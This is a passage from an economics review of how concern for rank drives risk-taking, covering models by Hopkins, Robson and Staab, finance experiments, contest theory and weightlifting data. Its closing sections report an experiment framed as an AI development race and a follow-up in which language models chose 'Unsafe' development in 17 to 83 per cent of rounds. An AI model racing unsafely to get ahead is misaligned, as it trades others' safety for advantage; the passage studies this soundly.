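where the subscripts again mark derivatives. The first term is ordinary risk aversion, which is negative. The bracket is positive. Its first part is the extra value of consumption to someone with a better reward, the same effect that Becker and colleagues assume, and Hopkins allows it to be zero. Its second part arises because richer people also spend more on competing. Their consumption rises more slowly than their wealth, or even falls, so its marginal utility does not decline as quickly as it would without the contest. If S′ is large enough, the positive terms win and people gamble.

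The slope S′ equals g/h, where g is the density of people at a given wealth and h is the density of rewards at the same rank. Spreading the rewards further apart lowers h, which raises S′ and encourages gambling. Spreading the endowments further apart lowers g and has the opposite effect. When competitors have similar wealth, a little extra moves one of them past many rivals, and when rewards are far apart, each place gained is worth a lot. Robson's additive condition depended on whether the density of people was rising or falling, while Hopkins's depends on how high it is.

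In one of Hopkins's examples, utility is (cs)^0.4, endowments are spread evenly between 1 and 5, and rewards are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Nobody wants a small fair gamble. If rewards instead run from 0.1 to 0.9, everyone with an endowment below 2.44, the poorest 36 per cent, wants one. Hopkins then widens the endowments to between 0.5 and 5.5 and reports that all gambling stops. His formula implies that gambling falls, but that the poorest 9 per cent still gamble.

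The poor gamble here because they expect a bad reward and would value a slightly better one highly, even if they are well off in absolute terms. Hopkins proves that the very poorest want to gamble when endowments and rewards have identical distributions, consumption and rewards enter utility symmetrically, and utility is either additive or of the form used in the example. This result fits the American lottery evidence better than Robson's additive model does. It isn't a case of limited liability, because the losers bear their losses in full, although their reward can never fall below the worst one on offer.

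The general results are weaker than the formula may suggest. Hopkins proves that inequality of rewards and inequality of endowments have these opposite effects only for people near the bottom, and only with further assumptions about how risk aversion changes as consumption and rewards increase. Higher up, more unequal rewards also make everybody spend more on competing, which leaves them less to consume, and consuming less usually makes them more cautious.

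Equality need not lead to gambling in Hopkins's model. In the models of Ray and Robson and of Becker and colleagues, people in an equal society always gamble until inequality reaches some minimum level. In Hopkins's model, that minimum depends on the rewards for rank. In a second example, where average wealth is 0.5, the most equal stable distribution of wealth ranges from 0.06 to 0.94 if rewards run from 0.1 to 0.9, but only from 0.33 to 0.67 if rewards run from 0.4 to 0.6. A society could therefore keep wealth as equal as it liked without anyone wanting to gamble, if it also made the rewards for the lowest and highest ranks similar enough.

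The 76-country survey that Hopkins cites measured willingness to take risks by asking people to make five choices between a lottery and a sure payment, and to rate their own willingness. It found a positive correlation with inequality. Hopkins's theory predicts this correlation if countries differ mainly in their rewards, but the opposite one if they differ mainly in the endowments people start with. The survey is therefore consistent with the theory but isn't much of a test of it, since a negative correlation would have been consistent too.

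A real test would need a measure of reward inequality that does not depend on wealth. Hopkins suggests marriage customs, which change slowly and which most people have to accept. If he is right, poor men should take more risks in societies that let a few men have many wives than in monogamous societies with similar starting wealth.

### Why people might value rank

One explanation of where concern for rank came from also involves marriage. In *The Evolution of Attitudes to Risk* (1996), which Hopkins summarises, Robson considers men who care about relative wealth because being richer than their rivals lets them attract several partners. Suppose the richer half of the men have two wives each and the poorer half have none. A man just below the middle has no wife to lose and could gain two by gambling. If success is measured in offspring, he should accept risks that a man in a strictly monogamous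 society would refuse. Women in the polygamous society face a narrower range of outcomes, so they have less reason to gamble on their rank.

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, explain concern for rank without assuming an evolved instinct. They observe that markets do not allocate everything people want, such as a good marriage, and that a person's status may determine how well they marry. In their model, people care about relative wealth because it improves their family's marriage prospects. Parents save more so that their children will marry well, but when all parents do this, their efforts cancel out. The same tastes can also support more than one stable social arrangement, so Cole and colleagues can explain why countries grow at different rates without assuming that their people want different things. Concern for rank could differ between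 countries for the same reason.

Staab (2020), in *The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, proposes that rank is useful because it settles who leads. Suppose two people hunt together. If one leads and the other follows, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If both try to lead or both hang back, they get nothing. When people cannot tell one another apart, the only stable behaviour is for each to lead two-thirds of the time, which gives each an average of 2/3. If instead whoever has consumed more always leads, every hunt succeeds, and even someone who always follows gets 1, which is more than 2/3.

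That rule works only if people differ. In a society of equals, people can create differences by gambling, even though gambling in itself leaves them worse off. Staab shows that a population that ignores relative consumption and avoids gambling can be invaded by people who gamble and use the results to decide who leads. The stable choices are those of someone who cares about rank. Someone who outranks a share r of the others earns an average of 1 + r from the hunts, so each step up in rank adds the same amount.

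The equal-start example fits this model closely. Let reproductive success be 2√c plus the average payoff from hunting, and let everyone start with 17/6. The equilibrium gambles are the same as before, and average success is 4.83. It would be 4.03 if no one gambled and the hunters chose at random. Gambling was wasteful when rank was only a source of satisfaction, but here it raises average success because rank prevents failed hunts.

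Gambling is a less efficient way to decide who leads than using age or order of arrival, which would give the hunters an average success of 4.87 without any gambling. Staab's explanation works best where no such signal exists, and it is hard to think of many human groups in which everyone looks alike in every respect except consumption. The mathematics would also allow a rule under which the person who had consumed less always led. Staab sets this aside because the usual rule is more intuitive, so the model does not fully explain why people want to be at the top.

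Staab's 2023 revision, *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, weakens the earlier version's claim that the gambling behaviour is evolutionarily stable, meaning that any rare alternative does worse. It claims only that the behaviour is neutrally stable, meaning that no rare alternative does better.

Robson's and Staab's accounts could explain why people want rank for its own sake, whereas parents in Cole and colleagues' model want it only for their children's marriages.

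## Experiments on rank and individual risk-taking

In an experiment, researchers can show people their rank without rewarding them for it, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. If those people take more risk than others who cannot see their rank, a plausible reason is that they care about rank itself.

### An unpaid league table

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested how rankings affect risk-taking among 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the main experiment, 252 professionals each managed a portfolio for eight periods. In each period they divided it between a safe asset, which returned 1.5 per cent, and a risky one, which returned 3.6 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 15.9 per cent. They could borrow at the safe rate and put up to twice their wealth into the risky asset. Professionals started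 with €90 and students with €30, and each had a one-in-five chance of receiving their final wealth in cash.

Participants played in groups of six. In some groups, people saw only their own results. In others, they also saw an anonymous table of every member's wealth and rank after each period, though rank did not affect pay. The remaining groups played a tournament in which the top three members received a half, a third and a sixth of the group's combined wealth, and the bottom three received nothing.

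The ranking table, which did not affect pay, did not clearly make professionals take more risk on average. *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021) reuses these data and reports that professionals put 97 per cent of their wealth into the risky asset without the table and 104 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the table made lower-ranked professionals take more risk than higher-ranked ones. Each step down the table added 5.1 percentage points to the share in the risky asset (standard error 1.6), or about 25 points from first place to last.

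Professionals also took more risk after losing money, whether or not they saw the table, as reference dependence predicts. These losses don't explain the effect of rank, because the estimate of that effect controls for each person's own returns. In Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), an earlier draft of the study with the same title, professionals who could not see the table took no more risk when they were behind the others.

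Money prizes added surprisingly little to the effect of rank, even though they gave someone in fifth place a purely financial reason to gamble, since he would lose no money by finishing sixth. In Kirchler and colleagues' draft, each step down in rank raised risk-taking by 7.8 points in the tournament and by 5.7 points with the unpaid table, but the samples were too small to tell whether the two effects differed.

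Students responded to rank only when it determined their pay. With the unpaid table, each step down added 1.6 points (standard error 1.3). The gap between this estimate and the one for professionals is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, which suggests but does not establish that professionals care about rank for its own sake and students do not.

The draft also shows why sample size matters. With 204 professionals, it reported that the unpaid table raised average risk-taking by a statistically significant 19 points. The researchers then added 48 people to the two groups being compared, and the estimate fell to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect of each step in rank fell only from 5.7 points to 5.1, which is a reason to take it more seriously than the average effect.

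The 2018 article reports that the rank effect held when the researchers described the task as an abstract lottery, when they reminded professionals of their jobs, and when a family member received the returns. The family result is weaker because it came from only 48 people and was marginally significant.

### When everyone learns who won

Lindner and colleagues added groups that faced a public announcement, which brought the total to 864 students and 330 professionals. At the start, they told some of these groups that the winner would be named to everyone in the room at the end, and the others that the loser would be. Participants neither gained nor lost money by being named.

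Students who never saw a league table invested 18 points more in the risky asset if they expected the winner to be named. Naming the loser added about 9 points, though this could be due to chance. When students also had the table, naming the winner added 26 points and naming the loser added 12. In this case, students who were behind took more risk than those ahead. The difference was 4.4 points for each step in rank, almost as large as among professionals with a private table.

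Professionals did not react to the announcements, although they were well short of the 200 per cent limit. Lindner and colleagues cautiously suggest that professionals already compete for the sake of their self-image, whereas students need an audience. The 150 professionals in the new groups, none of whom had been in the 2018 study, did show the rank effect again, at 4.2 points per step.

Naming the winner probably encourages more risk than naming the loser because someone in fourth place can fall to sixth without anyone noticing if only first place is recognized, but has a reason to be careful if the researchers name whoever comes last. Dijk (2016), in *For whom does social comparison induce risk-taking?*, mentions a related result by Schoenberg and Haruvy, who found larger price bubbles in experimental markets when traders learned how much the leader had rather than how much the laggard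 had.

An audience makes these results harder to attribute to a taste for rank alone, since students may expect admiration or teasing afterwards. The evolutionary psychologists Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby had reported in 2008 that men, but not women, made riskier choices about money when they believed that people of equal status were judging them. An effect limited to one sex and one kind of audience takes a large sample to establish. Kirchler and colleagues found no difference between men and women among the professionals they studied.

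### A fair gamble, and other people's money

Robson's theory concerns fair gambles, but the risky asset in the portfolio experiments had a higher average return than the safe one, so even a person with concave utility would buy some of it.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, come closer to testing this. They recruited 805 American finance professionals online and randomly assigned each a rank in a group of six, with starting wealth falling in steps of $4.50 from $54 for first place to $31.50 for last. Each professional then chose between a sure $2.25 and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning $9 and a 25 per cent chance of losing $18. The lottery also pays $2.25 on average, so choosing it over the sure payment is a fair gamble.

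The lottery's effect on expected rank depends on a player's starting rank. A player in first place falls four places after a loss, while a player in last place rises only one place after a win. The table below assumes that the other five players take the sure payment. Its last column gives the study's statistical estimate of the share of professionals who chose the lottery when they invested for themselves.

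| Starting rank | Places gained on average by gambling | Estimated share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1.00 | 45% |
| 2nd | −0.25 | 50% |
| 3rd | 0 | 54% |
| 4th | 0.25 | 58% |
| 5th | 0.50 | 63% |
| 6th | 0.75 | 67% |

The choices move in the direction that a taste for rank predicts. But nearly half the leaders took a gamble that put both their money and their rank at risk. Many people must therefore have had other reasons for gambling, or not much minded losing $18. Everyone in the experiment saw a ranking, so there is no comparison group without one.

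In three further versions, professionals invested for real clients. The researchers recruited 32 clients, who put up about $25,800 of their own money and agreed in writing to bear any losses. When professionals earned the same as their clients, the estimated share who gambled rose from 47 per cent in first place to 62 per cent in last. The range was similar, at 53 to 66 per cent, when professionals saw an on-screen reminder that the client was paying out of his own pocket.

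With a flat fee of $45, the range was 58 to 62 per cent, and rank no longer had a significant effect. This fits poorly with a pure taste for rank. A professional on a flat fee risks none of his own money, so concern for rank should have shown up most clearly here. Perhaps rank mattered to people mainly as a measure of their own earnings, or perhaps they did not regard a client's position as theirs. Kirchler and colleagues call the evidence tentative, because the effect of rank under flat pay did not differ reliably from its effect in the otherwise identical version with shared earnings.

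### Feeling poorer than other people

Fehr and Reichlin (2021), in *Status, Control Beliefs, and Risk-Taking*, manipulated where people thought they ranked in the country. They asked 914 respondents in a representative German survey to place their net wealth in one of five ranges. Half saw a list whose lowest range went up to €275,000, which covered four-fifths of the population, and about 80 per cent of them chose it. The other half saw a list whose top range began at €112,000. Somebody with €150,000 would therefore be in the lowest range of one list and the highest range of the other.

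The lists had a modest effect on how people saw their relative standing. In a separate sample of 987 people, 22 per cent of those who saw the list with high amounts thought they were better off than other households, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw the list with low amounts.

Respondents then chose one of six options, from a sure €50 to coin tosses with higher average payoffs and more risk. One in ten received the outcome in cash. Fehr and Reichlin estimated relative risk aversion, a measure of the curvature of utility on which zero means indifference to risk. It averaged 2.86 among people who saw the low amounts and was about 0.5 (19 per cent) lower among those who saw the high amounts. On average, people made to feel poor were still clearly risk-averse.

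This is hard to attribute to the mechanism in Robson's model. The median German had net wealth of about €60,000, so people who felt poor took more risk even though no prize in this task could have moved them noticeably up the distribution. They may have felt that they had fallen short, which would be reference dependence with other people's wealth as the reference point.

The effect came mainly from people who believed that fate and circumstances determine how their lives go, and people who felt in control of their lives did not respond. Fehr and Reichlin read their results as evidence that gambling is concentrated at the bottom, as Hopkins predicts, rather than in the middle, as Friedman and Savage supposed. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it shows that people take more risk when they feel they rank lower but does not compare people at known ranks.

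### Separating rank from distance

In the experiments with league tables, people with a lower rank were also further behind in money. In the lottery experiment, rank and money were perfectly correlated because each place was worth $4.50. In their 2016 draft, Kirchler and colleagues derive their predictions from a utility that depends on the gap between a person's return and a social reference point, such as the group's average, rather than on rank.

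Researchers can separate rank from distance by fixing the other person's income, so that in some cases the gamble cannot change who is ahead. In one such laboratory experiment, a player with 50 chose repeatedly between a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 100, and a coin toss that paid 100 or nothing. The player could therefore finish with anything from 50 to 150. A passive partner received 25, 125 or 175. In a control version, the player learned nothing about the partner's income.

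The player always ends up ahead of a partner who has 25 and behind one who has 175, so someone who cares only about rank should choose exactly as in the control version. If the partner has 125, the player can get ahead only by winning the toss or taking a sure amount of more than 75. Someone who wants higher rank should therefore toss more often than usual when the sure amount is below 75, and less often when it is above.

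The partner's income affected risk-taking both when the player could overtake the partner and when rank could not change. Rank alone therefore cannot explain the results, and the size of the income gap must also matter to some people. Players seemed to care more about getting ahead than about any guilt at having more.

A concern for distance can reduce risk aversion. Suppose each extra unit of money has a constant additional value a because it narrows the gap. Marginal utility then rises from u′ to u′ + a, while the curvature u″ stays the same. The usual measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, therefore falls to −u″/(u′ + a). The player becomes less risk-averse but still refuses every fair gamble.

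This form of distance can explain why professionals who were behind bought more of an asset with a good average return, but not why they took the fair lottery. Explaining that choice requires either a concern for rank or a utility curve that is convex below the reference point, as in prospect theory. A reference point that depends only on a person's own past wealth explains the league-table results poorly, because people in the portfolio experiment knew their own gains and losses whether or not they saw the table. One that depends on other people's wealth explains these results about as well as a taste for rank does.

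### Gloating, envy and opposite outcomes

Dijk separates the pleasure of being ahead from the pain of being behind. If an agent has x and a peer has y, utility is

U = u(x) + α·max(x − y, 0) − β·max(y − x, 0),

where α is the strength of gloating and β the strength of envy. Suppose both people stake g on a coin toss that pays R for each unit staked. If they win and lose together, they always tie. If one wins whenever the other loses, the agent is ahead by (R + 1)g half the time and behind by the same amount half the time. The comparison then adds

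½(α − β)(R + 1)g

to expected utility. This is positive only if gloating is stronger than envy, and Dijk shows that the same condition holds when the two stakes differ. Asking people whether they would rather have the same outcome as a peer or the opposite one therefore reveals which feeling is stronger.

Gloating and envy also affect how much people stake. When one person wins and the other loses, comparison with the peer adds ½(Rα − β) for each extra unit staked. Someone who gloats more than she envies should therefore stake more when she has a peer. When both win or lose together, someone who envies more than she gloats has a reason to match her peer's stake but less reason to exceed it. If she stakes less than her peer, she falls behind whenever they win.

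Only about a third of Dijk's subjects preferred opposite outcomes. They invested about 50 per cent more in the gamble than people who made the same decision without a peer. The other two-thirds did not invest significantly more than people without a peer, a difference that an average across all subjects would hide. The 50 per cent figure may overstate the effect of comparison, because subjects chose their preferred outcomes themselves, and those who preferred opposite outcomes may also like risk more.

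In a pair, opposite outcomes give each person an even chance of being first or last instead of a guaranteed tie. Someone who values each step in rank equally would be indifferent between these options, and someone who values the top step most would prefer opposite outcomes. Two-thirds of subjects did not prefer them, which is a problem for models that assume most people care mainly about the steps near the top. Robson's additive model does not need this assumption.

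When everyone takes the same gamble for equal stakes and wins or loses together, no one's rank changes. Kirchler and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Roussanov, which shows that people who compare themselves with others should be less averse to risks that affect only them than to risks they share. According to Dijk, Roussanov also argues that investors who mainly want to get ahead should hold less diversified portfolios.

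### Long shots and conflicting results

Students ignored an unpaid ranking when deciding how much risk to take, but responded to one when choosing what kind of risk. In *Rank Matters* (2014), Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler let students choose between assets that differed mainly in skewness and hardly at all in average return or variance. Those who were behind mostly bought assets with a small chance of a large gain, and those ahead mostly bought assets with a small chance of a large loss. Dijk says that students who were behind chose lottery-like assets even when rank carried no prize.

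This fits a concern for rank well. Someone far behind needs a large gain to overtake anyone, while a leader can protect the lead with small, likely gains. Overweighting small probabilities would make lottery-like assets attractive to leaders too. Schwerter found a similar pattern with a single peer. When the peer had more, people chose lotteries with a larger prize and a lower chance of winning it, as they would if they wanted to finish ahead.

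Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how people take risks when they are certain to stay ahead or behind. Linde and Sonnemans found in 2012 that people were less averse to risk when they were sure to have more than a peer, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts if the peer's income is the reference point. Gamba and colleagues used a similar design in 2017 and found that people took more risks when they were sure to have less, but also when they were far ahead. Rank could not change in either experiment, so a pure taste for rank predicts no difference in risk-taking, and neither result supports it.

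Dijk also reports two null results. Rohde and Rohde found that the risks other people faced had no significant effect on a person's own attitude to risk. In a 2015 experiment, Linde and Sonnemans asked people to choose between two options, each with three possible outcomes. Some people chose alone. Others were in groups of three, and each member received a different one of the three outcomes. The choices were the same in both cases. This is weak evidence against a concern for rank, because both options gave each group member an equal chance of finishing first, second or third. Someone who cares only about rank would have had no reason to choose differently in a group. The result counts more heavily against a concern for distance, since the gaps between members depended on the option.

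How people got their rank also seems to matter. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) ranked participants by luck, skill or effort and then offered them a risky investment. People with lower ranks took more risk, and the effect was stronger when rank reflected skill or effort. In Robson's utility function, a given rank has the same value however someone got it. These participants apparently disliked a low rank more when it reflected their own skill or effort, which supports the self-image explanation.

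### How large the effect is

In the portfolio experiment, professionals put about 91 per cent of their wealth into the risky asset when they were first and 117 per cent when they were last. On a €90 portfolio, this raises the standard deviation of one period's return from about €13 to €17. In the standard theory of portfolio choice, the share in the risky asset is inversely proportional to risk aversion, so people in last place behaved as though they were 22 per cent less risk-averse than people in first. This is a moderate effect, as is Fehr and Reichlin's 19 per cent, but they measured something different, so the closeness of the two figures may be a coincidence.

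The best evidence concerns finance professionals, who may be unusual. In a survey of 1,349 people, Kirchler and colleagues found that finance professionals cared more about relative performance than academics or the general population did, and nearly as much as professional athletes. Competitive people may choose finance, or the work may make them competitive, and the experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

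The papers also provide less independent replication than their number suggests. The 2018 and 2021 studies share their baseline and ranking groups, and about three-quarters of the professionals who invested for themselves in the 2020 study came from the 2018 one. Kirchler co-wrote all three, as well as *Rank Matters*.

The stakes were small throughout. In the 2021 study, professionals earned €48 on average and students €17, and both groups invested money that the researchers supplied. The clients in the 2020 study could lose their own money, but nobody faced private ruin. At such stakes, even a very weak taste for rank could change a choice. For a professional with $50,000 and logarithmic utility who is in last place in the lottery experiment, the extra risk of the fair gamble is equivalent to losing about a seventh of a cent, while the gamble gains her three-quarters of a place on average.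 She should take it if rising from last to first among six strangers is worth one cent to her.

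## Why leaders play safe and laggards gamble

People can gamble for rank without valuing rank itself. In a tournament, a contest whose prizes depend on the order of finish, they only need to want the prize. If the winner takes everything, a contestant faces only two outcomes, so each extra percentage point in his chance of winning adds the same amount to his expected utility, however much he dislikes risking money. Someone with concave utility would refuse a fair gamble over wealth but might accept one over points, because losing by ten points is no worse than losing by one.

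### One round left

Suppose a laggard is 1 point behind with one round left, and the change in the gap over that round follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If the standard deviation is 1, he wins 16 per cent of the time. If he can make a riskier move that raises the standard deviation to 2, he wins 31 per cent of the time. If the risky move also lowers his expected score by 0.3 points, he still wins 26 per cent of the time, so he takes the bet despite its negative expected value in points.

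More generally, a contestant who is d points behind and makes a move with mean m and standard deviation σ wins with probability

Φ((m − d)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The laggard's fraction is negative, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, which raises his chance of winning. To double the standard deviation from 1 to 2, he would accept an average cost of up to a full point.

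The leader has the opposite incentive. A contestant who is 1 point ahead wins 84 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 1, but only 69 per cent of the time if it is 2. He would give up as much as half a point on average to keep the standard deviation at 1.

The chance of winning is a convex function of the current gap for anyone who is behind and a concave one for anyone who is ahead. It plays the same role as reduced-form utility in Robson's model, but the convexity comes from the prize, whatever the contestants' tastes.

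A small increase in the standard deviation helps a contestant most when he is about one standard deviation behind, and helps less as he falls further back. Someone who is 4 points behind has almost no chance if he plays safe, and doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 gives him only a 2 per cent chance. If the risky move has any other drawback, such as the risk of injury or of losing a respectable third place, he may reasonably decide against it.

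The argument also weakens if competitors value the score itself as well as their rank. An investor who competes with his own savings loses money as well as the contest when a bet fails, so concave utility again discourages him from taking risks. This matters less for a fund manager who is betting other people's money, or for a ruler who expects to lose power anyway unless he wins a war.

### When the leader takes risks too

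A laggard with several rounds left must also decide whether to stay in the contest. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) is named after the long, desperate throw that a losing American football team makes at the end of a game. In the model, two contestants pay a running cost for as long as they compete. Each can make steady progress or choose a risky move, whose results vary randomly around their own average. Success arrives at an unpredictable time, and whoever is ahead then takes the whole prize. Either contestant can quit but cannot return.

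As long as the laggard stays in the contest, he always chooses the risky move, no matter how poor its average result. If he played safe, the leader could do the same and keep the gap constant until the end, so the laggard would be paying to take part in a contest he was certain to lose.

The laggard quits once he is too far behind. Suppose the leader takes a year on average to succeed, the prize is worth three years of running costs, and a year of risky moves yields the same average progress as a year of safe ones but with a standard deviation of 1. If the contestants do not discount the future, Liu's model implies that the laggard quits when he is 0.83 behind. Doubling the prize keeps him in until he is 1.28 behind, while a lower average from risky moves makes him quit sooner. Without a risky move, he would quit as soon as he fell behind.

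The leader never makes the risky move if its average result is no better than that of steady progress. If its average is much better, he makes it whatever the size of his lead, because it is a good investment. For improvements in between, up to about 0.41 a year in the example, he plays safe while the race is close but takes the risk once the laggard is about to quit. At that point a good result would drive the laggard out, and a bad one would probably still leave the leader ahead.

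Liu assumes that the two contestants' risks are independent, so the leader cannot protect his lead by copying the laggard's bet. When he can copy it, he keeps his lead whether the bet wins or loses, because both scores move together. In a yacht race, for example, the boat in front can follow its pursuer to the same side of the course, so both meet much the same wind.

How well a leader can protect a lead by copying the laggard's bets depends on whether the leader sees them first. Suppose the laggard is 1 point behind and can stake 2 points on either side of a coin toss. If the leader cannot bet, the laggard wins half the time. If the leader can see which side the laggard has backed and stake the same amount on it, the laggard never wins. If they must choose at the same time, each does best to bet two-thirds of the time, on a side picked at random, and the laggard wins a third of the time.

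A leader can neutralise a laggard's bet by copying it only if he learns of it in time and can get the same result from it. A weightlifter can't rely on this, because his own lift may fail when his rival's succeeds. A leader also can't easily copy several laggards who are betting on different things. Copying protects his lead, but if the bet fails he still loses as many points as the laggard.

### Ten contestants for one prize

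When many equal contestants compete for a single prize, nobody is behind at the start, but an average score is unlikely to win. Suppose ten contestants draw their scores from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. One of them finds a move that doubles his standard deviation but lowers his average score by 0.3 points. If only he uses it, his chance rises to 20 per cent. If all ten use it, each has a 10 per cent chance again, but their average score is lower. Anyone who then gave it up would win only 4 per cent of the time, so they all keep taking the risk.

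With two equal contestants, the same move would be a mistake because it would reduce the user's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 45. It would also be a mistake if nine of the ten contestants received equal prizes, because the user's chance of being the one left out would rise from 10 per cent to 29. Rewards for rank therefore encourage contestants to take risks when few of them can win and to be cautious when nearly all of them can.

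Seel and Strack's *Gambling in Contests* (2013) studies how much risk a contest can lead players to take. Every player starts with the same score, watches it move up and down at random, and decides when to stop, without seeing anyone else's score. A player whose score reaches zero has to stop, and the player with the highest final score wins the only prize. According to Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), Hvide (2002) was the first to explore why contests like this encourage so much risk-taking.

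If scores tend to drift downwards, each player would get the best average score by stopping at once. But if everyone did so, they would all tie. One player could then carry on until he was slightly ahead, and he would almost certainly get there before his score reached zero. The same incentive broke the tie between equal consumers in Ray and Robson's model.

Feng and Hobson (2016) explain in *Gambling in contests with random initial law* that, with two players and no drift, the final scores spread evenly between zero and twice the starting score. A player's chance of winning is then proportional to his score, so another fair gamble would not help him. Ray and Robson's equilibrium also ends with a similar linear relationship.

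More players make the outcome far more extreme. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) gives formulas for any number of players and any set of prizes in which a lower rank never earns more than a higher one. If ten players start with 100 and there is no drift, the formulas imply that final scores range from 0 to 1,000. The average is still 100, but 77 per cent of players finish below that, and half finish with less than 2, having gambled away nearly everything for a small chance of a very high score.

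If the organiser instead divides the same prize money equally among nine of the ten players, nobody finishes above 111, and only about 6 per cent lose more than half of what they started with. Players then only need to avoid coming last, which encourages negatively skewed gambles rather than the lottery-like ones that a single prize encourages. Nutz and Zhang prove that more unequal prizes always make players gamble for longer on average. In this example, the single prize makes them gamble 81 times as long.

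With downward drift, this behaviour leads to large losses. Suppose the ten players compete for one prize, and an hour's random movement has a standard deviation of 10.

| Average drift per hour | Average final score, from a start of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| −0.05 | 85 |
| −1.5 | 46 |
| −5 | 56 |

Seel and Strack found that players lose the most when the downward drift in their scores is moderate. Players lose little per hour when the drift is slight, and they stop much sooner when it is steep. With a moderate drift, they play long enough to lose more than half of their starting score on average, even though each could have kept all of it.

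An organiser may still want this. Nutz and Zhang show that a single prize always produces the highest expected top score, even when drift is negative and the average player does badly. That could suit a firm that needs only one good design. In Liu's model, however, contestants can quit to save their running costs, and a large second prize keeps the laggard trying. An organiser who wants the earliest possible success and has a large enough budget should therefore make the two prizes nearly equal.

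### Weightlifters and professional teams

Weightlifting offers a good test of these models because athletes announce the weight of each lift before attempting it, so researchers can measure how much risk an athlete chose separately from how well he lifted. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) did this in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, using data on professionals competing for large rewards.

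They found an inverted-U relationship between rank and risk-taking. Athletes just behind the leaders took more risk than the leaders did, while those near the bottom went back to safer lifts. An earlier working paper on the same subject, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, put the peak at sixth place.

The caution of the athletes at the bottom counts against the claim that people take more risk the further they fall behind. It fits better with the one-round example, in which extra risk does little for someone with a very large deficit. A lifter in twelfth place may see no realistic way to win a medal and prefer to make sure of a successful lift. That explanation is plausible, but the inverted U does not establish it. The inverted U also does not show whether the athletes near the top wanted medals or simply a higher place, since either motive could make them attempt heavier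 weights.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes underperformed when ranked near the top. Measuring risk by results alone would therefore be misleading, because a failed lift may reflect pressure rather than an ambitious choice of weight.

Evidence from professional teams is less favourable. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines a natural experiment in which one side started the contest with an advantage. Theory predicts that the side behind will take more risk in the final stage because it has nothing to lose, that an early win will make the leader try harder, and that leaders may sabotage their rivals. The study found no support for any of these effects. This does not refute the models, because a contest may offer few useful ways to add risk, but it is a reason not to assume that every losing side will gamble.

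### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) applied these ideas to AI development. The experiment paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

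Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything he had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which he had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

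These rules made a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who does the same will tie and earn 59 units. If he plays Unsafe once, he wins outright unless he has a setback. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, playing Unsafe once carries a risk of only 10 per cent, and he earns about 99 units on average.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and these failed. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the rate was 56 per cent in both groups. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they would play Unsafe, which did not happen. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. It played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference.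 (A chart caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.)

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that someone played Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had played it in the previous round.

The evidence that falling behind matters is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate comes from a regression that includes the player's first-round choice, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Without the first-round choice, the estimate is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions that estimate one effect of position for all situations, leaders are instead slightly more likely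 to choose Unsafe, although this could be due to chance.

Only one of several specifications produced a clear effect in the expected direction. That result is a reason to run a new experiment designed to test the effect of position, but it is weak evidence that the effect exists. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this part of their work as exploratory and warn that the estimates do not show cause and effect.

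Even a firm result would be hard to interpret, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units a round from playing Unsafe at no risk, so he would have had a reason to choose it even if he had no interest in catching up.

The experiment also dealt only with private ruin, where a setback took away the winner's earnings and left the other player's untouched. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether people would play Unsafe as often if a setback could ruin both players.

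### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in August 2026. Fernández Domingos and Han, who worked on the earlier study, are among the co-authors, so this follow-up is not an independent replication.

Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most models behaved much more uniformly than people did. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came close to the human average, but its sequences of moves did not match the human pattern.

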